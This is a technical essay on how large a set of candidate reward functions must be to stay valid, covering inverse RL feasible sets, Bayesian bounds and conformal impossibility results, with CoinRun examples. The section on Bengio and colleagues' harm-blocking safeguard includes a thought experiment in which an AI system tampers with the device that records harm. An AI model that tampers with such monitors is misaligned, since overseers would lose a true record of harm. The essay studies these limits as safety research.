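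$$R_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h].$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before the sum, but the definitions of its terms require a minus.) $V_h(s)$ is the total reward the expert expects from state $s$ onwards, and can be any number. $A_h(s,a)$ is how much worse the unused action is, and can be any non-negative number.

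In a task with 100 states, four actions and ten steps, a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, the formula leaves 1,000 free values of $V$ and 3,000 free non-negative values of $A$. The expert's behaviour therefore rules out some reward functions but does not determine any of the 4,000 numbers.

The feasible set also contains every constant reward function, since all policies are equally good under a constant. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant −1 gives every policy the lowest possible total, so the worst-case rule can't distinguish between policies. An agent has to compare them in some other way, for example by the most they could lose relative to the best policy under each candidate. As long as the dynamics stay the same, the expert's policy loses nothing under any candidate in the set. Minimizing the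 largest possible loss then amounts to copying the expert, so the set offers an advantage over plain imitation only when something changes.

### Estimating the feasible set

The learner usually has to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy from samples. Lindner and colleagues call an estimated set of reward functions good if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every truly feasible reward function has a close counterpart in the set and every member of the set has a close counterpart that is truly feasible. They compare the first condition to "recall" and the second to "precision". Two reward functions are close if optimizing one instead of the other lowers performance by at most $\epsilon$.

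With a simulator that the learner can query in any state, uniform sampling meets this standard with a number of samples of the order

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\, M K}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step, $M$ the number of states and $K$ the number of actions. For the task above, with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible total), this is about 40 million samples before constants and logarithms.

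Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that any algorithm of this PAC type needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, even when the expert never randomizes and the rewards and dynamics are linear functions of a few known features. If the expert's policy is known, the dependence on the number of states disappears.

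To avoid this limit, they classify reward functions one at a time instead of estimating the whole set. They measure how compatible each function is with the expert's behaviour by how far the expert falls short of the best policy under that function. In the linear setting, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^5 d\,(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the number of features, and this bound no longer depends on the number of states. If the expert is optimal, its shortfall under $R^*$ is zero, so a learner that estimates every shortfall to within $\epsilon$ and accepts every function whose estimate is at most $\epsilon$ will never reject $R^*$.

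An estimated set can pass the recall test without containing $R^*$, as long as it contains a reward function close to it. Lazzati and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions, up to scaling, as the largest total difference that any policy would accumulate over the states and actions it visits. In the original environment, leaving out $R^*$ does little harm, since the worst-case value over the set exceeds the value under $R^*$ by at most that distance. But the distance excludes states that no policy can reach in that environment. If the dynamics change and the agent can reach those states, the nearby reward function may differ from $R^*$ there by any amount.

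Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require actual containment. Their learner has only fixed records of behaviour and cannot explore. Even infinitely many records leave the dynamics unknown for states and actions outside the data support, so the feasible set itself is not learnable. Their algorithm, PIRLO, instead produces two sets that bracket it with high probability:

$$\hat F_{\text{inner}} \subseteq F \subseteq \hat F_{\text{outer}}.$$

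The outer set contains, roughly, every reward function that would make the expert optimal under some dynamics that the records don't rule out. The worst-case rule should use this set because it contains $R^*$ whenever $F$ does. It needs more samples than an estimate that is merely close, and it grows as the data support shrinks.

### When the dynamics change

In an illustration by Lindner and colleagues, an agent can take any of several paths to different objects, and a person recommends the path to a carrot. The person might prefer treasure but know it is very hard to reach.

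Suppose the carrot is worth 1 and the treasure is worth $v \ge 0$. The carrot path always succeeds, and the treasure path succeeds one time in 20. Recommending the carrot is optimal when $v/20 \le 1$, so the recommendation limits the feasible values of $v$ to between 0 and 20. Then someone builds a bridge, and the treasure path succeeds nine times in ten.

The range from 0 to 20 still contains the person's true $v$, since it comes from a choice they made before the bridge existed. But it no longer determines which path is best, because the treasure is the better goal whenever $v$ is above 1.11, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

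The dynamics $p$ in the formula for feasible rewards are the ones under which the expert acted, so the system must use the old success rate to compute this range. Combining the old recommendation with the new success rate would give an upper bound of 1.11 on $v$ and exclude a true value of 15.

The range also doesn't determine how cautious the agent should be. The worst-case rule picks the carrot because the treasure might be worth nothing, but this gives up an expected 17 if $v$ is 20. An agent that minimized the most it could give up by choosing wrongly would pick the treasure and risk giving up 1.

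Most inverse reinforcement learning methods return a single reward function, which has no such protection. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert's behaviour, no method can guarantee that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics has the right optimal policies under another. The same holds when the discount factor, which determines how much less later rewards count, differs even slightly between learning and use.

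The reason is easiest to see with a transformation called potential shaping. Take any function $\varphi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\varphi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\varphi(s')$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a long run, each step's subtracted term cancels on average with the term that the next step adds, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Under new dynamics $p'$, the terms no longer cancel, and each step has a leftover reward of

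$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big(p'(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,\varphi(s').$$

No behaviour under $p$ can reveal $\varphi$, and a large $\varphi$ makes the leftover reward large.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies experts who randomize, taking better actions more often. The frequencies of these actions determine the reward function up to potential shaping. Earlier work had shown that two such experts with the same reward function but suitably different dynamics determine it up to a constant, if the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample showing that this result is fragile with finite data.

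The example has two states and two actions, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, they have a very small effect. The reverse of the true reward function explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward will tend to leave state 1. A set that is valid for finite data from the first two environments has to contain both the true function and its reverse.

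Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, for reward functions from a bounded class, a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics. The error bound grows with the angle between the sets of shaping terms for the old and new dynamics. Demonstrations in several sufficiently different environments can in principle yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments so that fewer demonstrations are needed. But this requires new data, which a fixed set built from past behaviour does not use.

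### Performance bounds from a few demonstrations

Before the work on feasible sets, researchers used probability to narrow down the candidate reward functions. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want an upper bound on its policy loss, the difference in value between the best policy and the robot's policy under the demonstrator's unknown reward function.

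Their Bayesian method starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it on the demonstrations to get a posterior. Each reward function is a weighted sum of known features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to 1. The demonstrator chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{c\,Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best total reward available after that action and $c$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The method draws many reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy loss under each and reports a high quantile of the losses, such as the 95th percentile.

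It also adds a margin for the limited number of draws. The paper's "95% confidence" comes from this margin, which shrinks with more computing time but not with more demonstrations. The claim that the true loss is below the 95th percentile depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator.

The experiments used 200 random navigation tasks, each on a 9-by-9 grid. With one demonstration, the average bound on the loss was 0.94. Across the experiments, the bound was above the true loss 98% of the time. An earlier bound, which does not use a prior, gave 142.59 with one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

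This is a big improvement, but the test favored the method because the researchers drew the true reward functions at random from the same space over which they had assumed a uniform prior. When demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate for $c$ up to 10. At $c = 50$, which treats the demonstrations as almost perfect, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

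The posterior is over reward functions, so it also applies to starting points that the demonstrations didn't include. In one example, the agent sees a single demonstration that avoids a red area, then has to start from somewhere else. The demonstration doesn't show how bad red is. The most likely reward function makes red only slightly worse than white, and the policy that fits this function keeps less distance from red than a policy that Brown and Niekum improved step by step to reduce the 99th percentile of its loss. Their policy stays away from red because some plausible reward functions make red much worse.

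A separate test in a driving simulator shows why the method avoids the absolute worst case. After one demonstration of safe driving, the probabilistic bound ranked a safe policy ahead of one that ignored other cars, and both ahead of one that tried to hit them. A bound that allowed any feature weights ranked the safe policy last, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator did.

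### A floor under the posterior

A Bayesian posterior can also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the truth being a random draw from the prior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a countable collection of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to entire sequences of observations. One of them, the truth, generates the data. Let $P(*)$ be its prior probability and $P(* \mid D_t)$ its posterior after $t$ observations. Building on earlier work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, they show that

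$$\Pr\Big( P(* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\, P(*) \text{ for every } t \Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least 99%, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below a hundredth of its prior, however much data arrives. Each observation can depend on everything that came before, including the agent's own actions, so the observations don't have to be independent or exchangeable.

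The proof follows the quantity $W_t = 1/P(* \mid D_t)$, which is large when the truth looks implausible. Let $w_j$ be the current posterior of theory $j$ and $q_j(z)$ the probability that it assigns to the next observation being $z$. By Bayes' rule, after observing $z$, the new value is

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, q_j(z)}{w_*\, q_*(z)}.$$

Observations actually occur with the true probabilities $q_*(z)$, so the average of $W_{t+1}$ is

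$$\sum_{z:\,q_*(z)>0} q_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j\, q_j(z)}{w_*\, q_*(z)} \;=\; \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j \sum_{z:\,q_*(z)>0} q_j(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_*} \;=\; W_t.$$

The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of probabilities that is at most 1. A process whose average next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. If no theory gives any probability to observations whose true probability is zero, the average next value equals the current value and the process is a martingale.

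For example, suppose the truth and one rival each have a posterior of one half, so $W_t = 2$. Under the truth, the next observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and under the rival it is 1 with probability 0.9. After a 1, the posterior on the truth falls to $0.5/1.4$, so $W = 2.8$. After a 0, it rises to $0.5/0.6$, so $W = 1.2$, and the average of the two values is still 2.

Ville's inequality, proved by Jean Ville in 1939, bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level $\lambda$ by its starting value divided by $\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can profit on average by buying the share and waiting for a hundredfold rise, so the probability of such a rise is at most 1%. Here the starting value is $1/P(*)$, so setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(*))$ gives a probability of at most $\delta$,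 which establishes the floor.

To apply this to reward functions, let each candidate $R_i$ be a theory of how designers label situations, with some probability of error. Only the labels need to follow the theory, so the calculation above holds however someone picks the next situation, as long as they cannot see its label in advance. The floor therefore still holds if the data begin with ordinary levels, switch to displaced coins and end with levels that an adversary designed to be confusing.

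The floor cannot be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory assigns probability $\delta$ to the first observation being a 1, a rival theory assigns it probability 1, and the two make identical predictions afterward. With probability $\delta$, the first observation is a 1, and the posterior on the true theory falls to about $\delta$ times its prior. It stays there because no later observation distinguishes the two theories.

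### What the floor costs

The floor gives a candidate set made up of every hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\delta P(*)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true hypothesis at all times, so an agent can consult it after each observation without correcting for repeated looks.

Posterior probabilities add up to 1, so at most $1/(\delta P(*))$ hypotheses can be in the set. Suppose the truth has a prior of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, which is what it would get if describing it took 20 binary digits and each digit halved the prior. With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is

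$$\frac{2^{20}}{0.01} = 104{,}857{,}600.$$

The set the system must keep can therefore hold about 100 million hypotheses, but only if the prior covers many hypotheses less likely than the truth. If the prior is uniform over $2^{20}$ hypotheses, the set can hold at most about a million, and the rule drops a hypothesis once its posterior falls below a hundredth of its prior.

Data can make the set far smaller, but only if the candidate reward functions disagree on them. If two reward functions agree on every training level, as the coin and right-hand-end rewards do, seeing more such levels doesn't change their posterior odds.

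In practice, we have to choose the threshold $\alpha$ without knowing $P(*)$, the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The probability of excluding the true hypothesis is at most $\alpha/P(*)$. If the true reward function is complicated and has a much smaller prior than expected, this bound can exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

### From the floor to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues use the floor to decide which actions an AI system may take. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm, where harm can be any yes-or-no outcome. The system computes the highest of these probabilities over a set of plausible theories and blocks the action if it is too high. If $\alpha < \delta P(*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, this maximum is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

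Their set is slightly more inclusive than the one above. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked higher.

They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require computing the set. The bound is the highest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by $\delta P(*)$. With the numbers above, dividing by $\delta P(*)$ multiplies the product by about 100 million. A theory with a posterior of one in a million that predicts certain harm would then make the bound about 105, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

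The paper tests the method in a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The theories are the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion, which counts as harm and ends the episode. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several safeguards.

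When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. In between, the safeguard did about as well as averaging the harm probability over the posterior. For a guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires $\alpha$ below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end.

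In a separate test without a safeguard, the maximum was above the true harm probability far more often than the theorem guarantees, even when $\alpha$ was large. That overall frequency is misleading because the overestimates were mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an underestimate.

One of the paper's thought experiments involves two theories of what the system's label means: that harm occurred, or that the recording device registered harm. While the device works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds don't change, and for a small enough $\alpha$ the set is likely to contain both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the device as harm, the safeguard can block even the first attempt to tamper. Once the device fails, the labels match the recording theory, and the guarantee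 no longer applies to the theory about actual harm.

### The assumptions that do the work

The floor is useful only if the truth has a positive prior, an assumption called realizability. If $P(*) = 0$, then $\delta P(*) = 0$ and the floor guarantees nothing. Whether realizability is plausible for human values is contested. The version space needs the same assumption, and feasible sets need a version of it in which the expert is optimal, or suboptimal by a known amount, for some reward function the learner can represent.

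The true reward function must also have generated the data in the way the theory assumes. Suppose a system has two candidates with equal priors, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and assumes that designers mislabel 1% of endings at random. With $\delta = 0.01$, the floor for each candidate is 0.005. The designers want the coin, but a labeller marks every arrival at the right-hand wall as a success. Each such label on a run where the agent missed the coin divides the odds of the true candidate by 99. Its posterior is 0.01 after one of these labels and about 0.0001 after two, which is below the floor, so the system discards it.

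The theorem allows for random errors at the stated rate, so two in a row would have been rare. But the labeller's errors are systematic, and they occur in exactly the situations that distinguish the candidates. A shift in situations can remove $R^*$ from the set only if it makes people label badly. A concept shift can also remove the old $R^*$, since labels that reflect a changed mind are evidence against it.

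The system also has to compute the posterior accurately. For a prior of $2^{-20}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold is about one in 100 million, so a posterior error of one in a million could remove the true reward function from the set. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate posteriors with neural networks, and they list as open problems the effect of approximation errors and the risk that an agent learns to exploit them.

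## How large a set must be to stay valid under every possible extrapolation

After the coin moves, the version space built from 500 CoinRun labels contains both the intended reward and "reach the right-hand end". No method can reliably keep one and drop the other if the coverage guarantee has to hold whichever of the two the designers intended.

### Two worlds, one dataset

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two reward functions that agree on every situation the data can contain but disagree somewhere else. Suppose the designers intend $R_1$ in one world and $R_2$ in another, and label the same situations in both. They give the same labels, so the dataset $D$ has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the candidate set $S(D)$ that a system computes from it.

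If the system's guarantee is to hold in both worlds, then

$$\Pr(R_1 \in S(D)) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(R_2 \in S(D)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Both statements are about the same random set. Each function is missing from it with probability at most $\alpha$, so at least one is missing with probability at most $2\alpha$, and

$$\Pr(R_1 \in S(D) \text{ and } R_2 \in S(D)) \ge 1-2\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains both functions at least 90% of the time, although the designers intend only one. Collecting more data of the same kind or randomizing the method doesn't change this.

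The argument extends to any number of extrapolations. If $R_1, \dots, R_K$ all agree on the data support, the expected number of them in the set is the sum of their separate probabilities of being there:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\#\{k : R_k \in S(D)\}\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(R_k \in S(D)) \ge K(1-\alpha).$$

For ten extrapolations and $\alpha = 0.05$, a valid set contains at least 9.5 of the ten on average. A system can meet this bound exactly by keeping all ten half the time and dropping one at random the other half. The set then omits each extrapolation with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$.

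Suppose an agent could reach 20 level endings of a kind that never occurs in training, and that each could count as a success or a failure. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways to label these endings, and all of them fit the training data. If a set must include the correct labeling with at least 95% probability, whichever labeling is correct, it must contain at least 996,147 of them on average.

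Such a set also gives almost no information about the new endings. On average it omits at most 5% of the functions, so the probability that it omits half or more is at most 10%. For each ending, exactly half of all the functions label it a success, so a set with more than half of the functions includes some that label it a success and some that label it a failure. With probability at least 90%, the set therefore leaves all 20 verdicts open. If the set includes every function, the worst-case rule gives every novel situation the lowest possible reward. The agent then avoids novel situations when it can and has no basis for choosing among them when it can't.

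In CoinRun itself, the obvious extrapolations are "reach the coin", "reach the right-hand end" and "run towards a tall, left-facing wall". A set that is 95% valid for each contains all three at least 85% of the time. A set of these three is small enough for an agent to work with. If the level lets the agent turn back, it can run to the wall at the right-hand end and then return for the coin, which scores well under all three. How hard it is to act on a valid set depends on how many extrapolations the guarantee has to allow for and how badly they conflict.

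The argument still holds if the system sees unlabelled pictures of the new levels, like those Armstrong and colleagues used, because the pictures have the same distribution whichever reward the designers intended. The pictures can help a system notice that the coin and the wall are separate features, but they contain no evidence about which one the designers meant to reward. The single bit of human feedback in the experiment does contain such evidence, because the human's answer depends on the intended reward.

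A valid set must usually contain both $R_1$ and $R_2$ even if the training data can include situations that distinguish them, as long as those situations are rare enough. Suppose one training ending in 10,000 would distinguish the two functions, and the designers label 500 endings. The data can depend on which function is true only if the sample includes at least one such ending, which happens 4.9% of the time. A set with 95% coverage whichever function is true must therefore contain both at least 85% of the time, because $1 - 0.10 - 0.049 \approx 0.85$.

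### A shift that nobody announces

A similar limit applies to the sets of answers that conformal methods produce. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, considers a procedure that receives cases one at a time. At each time $t$ it sees the situation $X_t$, issues a set for the answer $Y_t$, and then learns the answer. Let $\nu_t$ be the probability that the set misses, given everything seen up to that point. The ideal guarantee would be

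$$\Pr(\nu_t \le \alpha \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Researchers have obtained coverage guarantees for independent draws from one distribution, and under distribution shift when they know how much more or less likely the shift makes each case.

Fang proves that without such knowledge it is impossible, unless the procedure gives up on bounded sets. Take any data-generating process and any time $t^*$, and suppose that the procedure's set at that time is always bounded. Then for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 there is a second process, identical up to and including the situation $X_{t^*}$, under which

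$$\Pr(\nu_{t^*} \ge 1-\varepsilon) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The proof moves the answer far outside the range where the set usually lies. Because the set is bounded, some number $K$ is large enough that the set lies between $-K$ and $K$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the second process, the answer comes from a normal distribution centred far enough away to fall between $-K$ and $K$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a centre of 12.33 and a standard deviation of 1 are enough. The procedure has to output its set before the answer is available, so the set has the same distribution as before and almost certainly doesn't contain the answer.

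The argument carries over to rewards when the data could not contain the new situation, such as a level with a displaced coin. Fang's two processes then correspond to two reward functions that agree on everything so far and differ on this one case. The analogy does not hold in a familiar situation, because Fang's shift changes the correct answer there, which makes it a concept shift, whereas a fixed $R^*$ gives that situation the same value as before.

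The proposition also assumes that answers can be any real number. If designers rate situations from 0 to 10, every set is bounded, including the trivial one, so the proposition as stated does not apply, but the idea behind its proof still works. If the procedure leaves the rating 10 out of its set with probability greater than $\delta$, a shift that makes 10 the certain answer breaks the guarantee. Every possible rating must therefore be in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is the two-worlds result for a single situation.

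Fang responds by controlling the average of the miss rates over time, but the early sets must still be very large. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one certain miss among fewer than 20 predictions pushes the average above 5%. Since a shift could come at any time, each of the first 19 sets must be unbounded with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Familiar situations in unknown proportions

Both arguments so far use a situation for which the data contain no answers. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) shows that even if the shift is purely in the covariates and every new situation could also have appeared in the old data, this is not enough to guarantee coverage at a finite sample size.

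In their setting, the system sees situations with answers from an old setting and situations without answers from a new one. The correct judgment of a situation is the same in both, and the old setting's support includes the new one's. The system doesn't know the ratio, that is, how much more or less common each situation is in the new setting. Suppose its sets cover the answer in the new setting with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution of this kind in which situations and answers vary continuously. Their Theorem 1 then gives, for almost every number $y$,

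$$\Pr(y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If answers can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length of } C(X)] = \int \Pr(y \in C(X))\,dy \ge \int (1-\alpha)\,dy = \infty.$$

The set is unbounded with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even when the actual shift is mild or there is no shift at all. This is because the system has to allow for harmful shifts that would have produced much the same data.

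The proof turns the prediction set into a statistical test of conditional independence, the hypothesis that the answer doesn't depend on the setting once the situation is fixed. The test uses one more case and its answer. If the case comes from the new setting, the test rejects the hypothesis when the answer falls outside the set. If it comes from the old setting, the test rejects at random with probability $\alpha$. When the hypothesis is true, the coverage guarantee ensures the test rejects with probability at most $\alpha$.

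Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, if situations vary continuously, any test that rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever conditional independence holds also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ when it fails. Suppose it fails, and answers in the new setting are spread evenly between 1,000 and 1,001. The set must then contain these answers with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on average over that range. Because the system never sees answers from the new setting, it would produce the same sets in an ordinary world with the same visible data, where all the answers might lie between 0 and 10. The choice of range was arbitrary, so the sets must contain almost every number with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

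Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the result on tests with a technique they call sample–resample. Suppose we draw ten million cases from a world where the hypothesis is false, treat them as the whole population, and then draw 500 cases from that population. The chance that any case turns up twice is about 1.2%, so the sample is nearly indistinguishable from 500 fresh draws. But no situation occurs more than once in the population, so the situation alone determines both the answer and the setting. Once the situation is known, the answer can't depend on the setting. The hypothesis is therefore true of the population, and a valid test can reject it with probability at most $\alpha$. The test's chance of rejecting in the original world can't be more than about 1.2 percentage points higher, and that excess shrinks to zero as the population grows.

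A reward function like the one in this proof would be very irregular. Two CoinRun levels could differ only slightly in the coin's position and have unrelated values. The shift could then be between two nearly identical groups of levels with different correct judgments. Few designers would intend such a function, so the theorem is weaker evidence about real preferences than the comparison of "coin" with "right-hand end", where both candidates are reasonable.

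The theorem also differs from the reward problem in that it concerns the next rating, not whether the set contains a whole function. It assumes that ratings vary continuously even for a fixed situation, so it does not apply to perfectly consistent designers. But containing a whole function requires covering every situation at once, which is harder than the goal Yang and colleagues show to be unattainable.

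Neither a PAC guarantee nor a coarser rating scale helps keep the set small. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove that a PAC set with error level $\alpha$ and failure probability $\delta$ must contain almost every possible answer, each with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$, which is 90% when both are 0.05. They report a similar result for discrete answers, which would include ratings from 0 to 10 or "success" and "failure".

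Yang and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge, either of which would restore the finite-sample guarantee. One is the ratio between the old and new frequencies of each situation, which a 2019 method by Tibshirani and co-authors uses to reweight old cases. The other is the distribution of answers in each situation. If the design team is consistent, knowing this distribution means knowing $R^*$, so the system would not need a candidate set.

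Both teams settle for guarantees that become accurate only as the data grow. A similar relaxation helps with conditional independence testing. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) constructs a test whose error rate approaches $\alpha$ for each distribution separately and which beats random guessing against every alternative. The paper also proves that every test of this kind does barely better than guessing against some alternatives, however much data it gets.

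### Coverage in every single case

Statisticians knew a related limit before they studied unknown shifts. It applies when a set must cover the answer with probability $1-\alpha$ in each possible situation, not just on average. If no single situation has positive probability, no method can achieve this for all distributions without returning uninformative sets, such as the set of all possible answers. Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

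This is the two-worlds argument with worlds that differ only in a very small region. When situations vary continuously, any situation $x$ has a neighbourhood so small that 500 draws will almost certainly miss it. In a second world, answers inside that neighbourhood are completely different. The data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the set at $x$ must cover the answers from both. The argument fails when there are only a few distinct situations and each comes up many times, because the data then include answers for each of them.

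Hore and Barber illustrate the compromise with a medical example. A method may not be able to guarantee 90% coverage for patients who are exactly 25.75 years old, but it might guarantee this on average over any five-year age range. Barber and co-authors proved in 2021 that even this weaker guarantee becomes impossible if the collection of groups is too rich. Richness is measured by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way.

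For a single group chosen in advance, the method can calibrate on the cases in that group. This doesn't help with levels where the coin is displaced if the calibration data contain none of them, because the set then includes every candidate reward function.

Hore and Barber also point out that a guarantee for every covariate shift would have to hold for the shift that puts all its weight on a single situation. It would therefore imply coverage in every situation separately, which is impossible. Their method guarantees approximate coverage for a limited class of shifts.

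The version space is valid in every situation if the labels are correct, because someone has already reduced all conceivable reward functions to 1,000 candidates. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which apply to methods that must work for every distribution. A finite list of candidates rules out most distributions before any data arrive.

### Paying for a smaller set

A set smaller than the bound $K(1-\alpha)$ loses its guarantee under at least some extrapolations. If ten extrapolations fit the data equally well and a 95% set contains only two of them, the guarantee fails for at least some of the ten. The data are the same whichever extrapolation is true, so the choice of which ones to leave unprotected cannot have come from the data.

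One option is to ask for validity only on average under a prior, which assigns a probability $w_k$ to each extrapolation:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Pr(R_k \in S(D)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Averaging coverage over a prior does not shrink the set if ten extrapolations are equally probable, because the expected number in the set is again at least 9.5. A lopsided prior allows a much smaller set. If the prior gives 0.96 to the coin, 0.02 to the right-hand end and 0.02 to the tall wall, the set {coin} meets the 95% requirement. But its coverage is 100% if the designers want the coin and zero if they want anything else.

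If the prior gives the 0.96 to the right-hand end instead, the set {right-hand end} has the same formal guarantee. The data cannot show that this prior is worse, because all three functions fit the training levels equally well. Preferring simple rules doesn't settle which prior is better either, because "reach the right-hand end" might well be simpler to describe than "reach the coin".

A prior can be well founded, for example if a company has records of what the designers of 100 earlier games turned out to want when similar features stopped occurring together. Those records are additional data, and they help only if the new project resembles the old ones. The posterior floor of Bengio and colleagues also protects designers with unusual wishes, but it can require a very large candidate set.

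Restricting the class of reward functions is the other common remedy, and it's easy to overestimate how much a restriction does. Suppose the designers' rating must have the form

$$R = w_1 \cdot [\text{touches the coin}] + w_2 \cdot [\text{reaches the right-hand end}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and neither weight is negative. This class has only two unknown numbers. In the training levels the two events always happen together, so a rating of 10 for success establishes that $w_1 + w_2 = 10$ and nothing more. Reaching the end without the coin could still be worth anything from 0 to 10. To do better, the class would have to exclude one of the two features, and choosing which one is the original problem.

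Statisticians face the same choice with conditional independence tests. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) concludes that a test needs extra assumptions to have any useful power. The assumptions it lists from earlier work include a known parametric model, a known or accurately estimated conditional distribution, shape restrictions, and smoothness. Each excludes the highly irregular distributions that the impossibility proofs rely on.

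Smoothness is probably the most natural assumption for rewards, and it produces sets that grow with distance from the data. Suppose the correct rating can change by at most half a point for each tile the coin moves, and touching the coin always earned 10 when it was next to the wall. Touching it four tiles away must then be worth between 8 and 10. At 20 tiles, the interval covers the whole 0-to-10 scale.

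This is a sensible way to extrapolate, but the half point per tile is an assumption. The coin never moved in training, so the training levels fit any rate equally well. If the true rate is one point per tile, the coin four tiles away might be worth only 6, and an interval from 8 to 10 would miss it. The choice of distance measure also matters. A coin one tile from the wall is close to the training data when distance is measured in tiles, but a designer who cared about reaching the wall might think that one tile changes the reward completely.

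## When the intended reward was never among the candidates

Shrinking a candidate set by assuming smoothness, or by listing the features a reward may depend on, can exclude the intended reward $R^*$ before any data arrive. If it does, the probability that the set contains $R^*$ is zero for every dataset. The version space and the posterior floor both depend on realizability, the assumption that the class includes $R^*$.

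Data sometimes reveal that the intended reward is missing from the candidates. If designers label 500 CoinRun endings without mistakes and none of the 1,000 candidates fits them all, the version space is empty. But if the candidates include "reach the right-hand end" and no coin reward, the designers get no such warning, because "reach the right-hand end" fits every training ending.

### Covering the closest candidate

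If a class of candidates omits the truth, a confidence set can still cover the candidate closest to the truth. In *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025) show how to construct such sets for probability distributions. Their results apply to reward functions if each candidate is paired with a theory of how designers label situations, because each candidate then assigns probabilities to labels.

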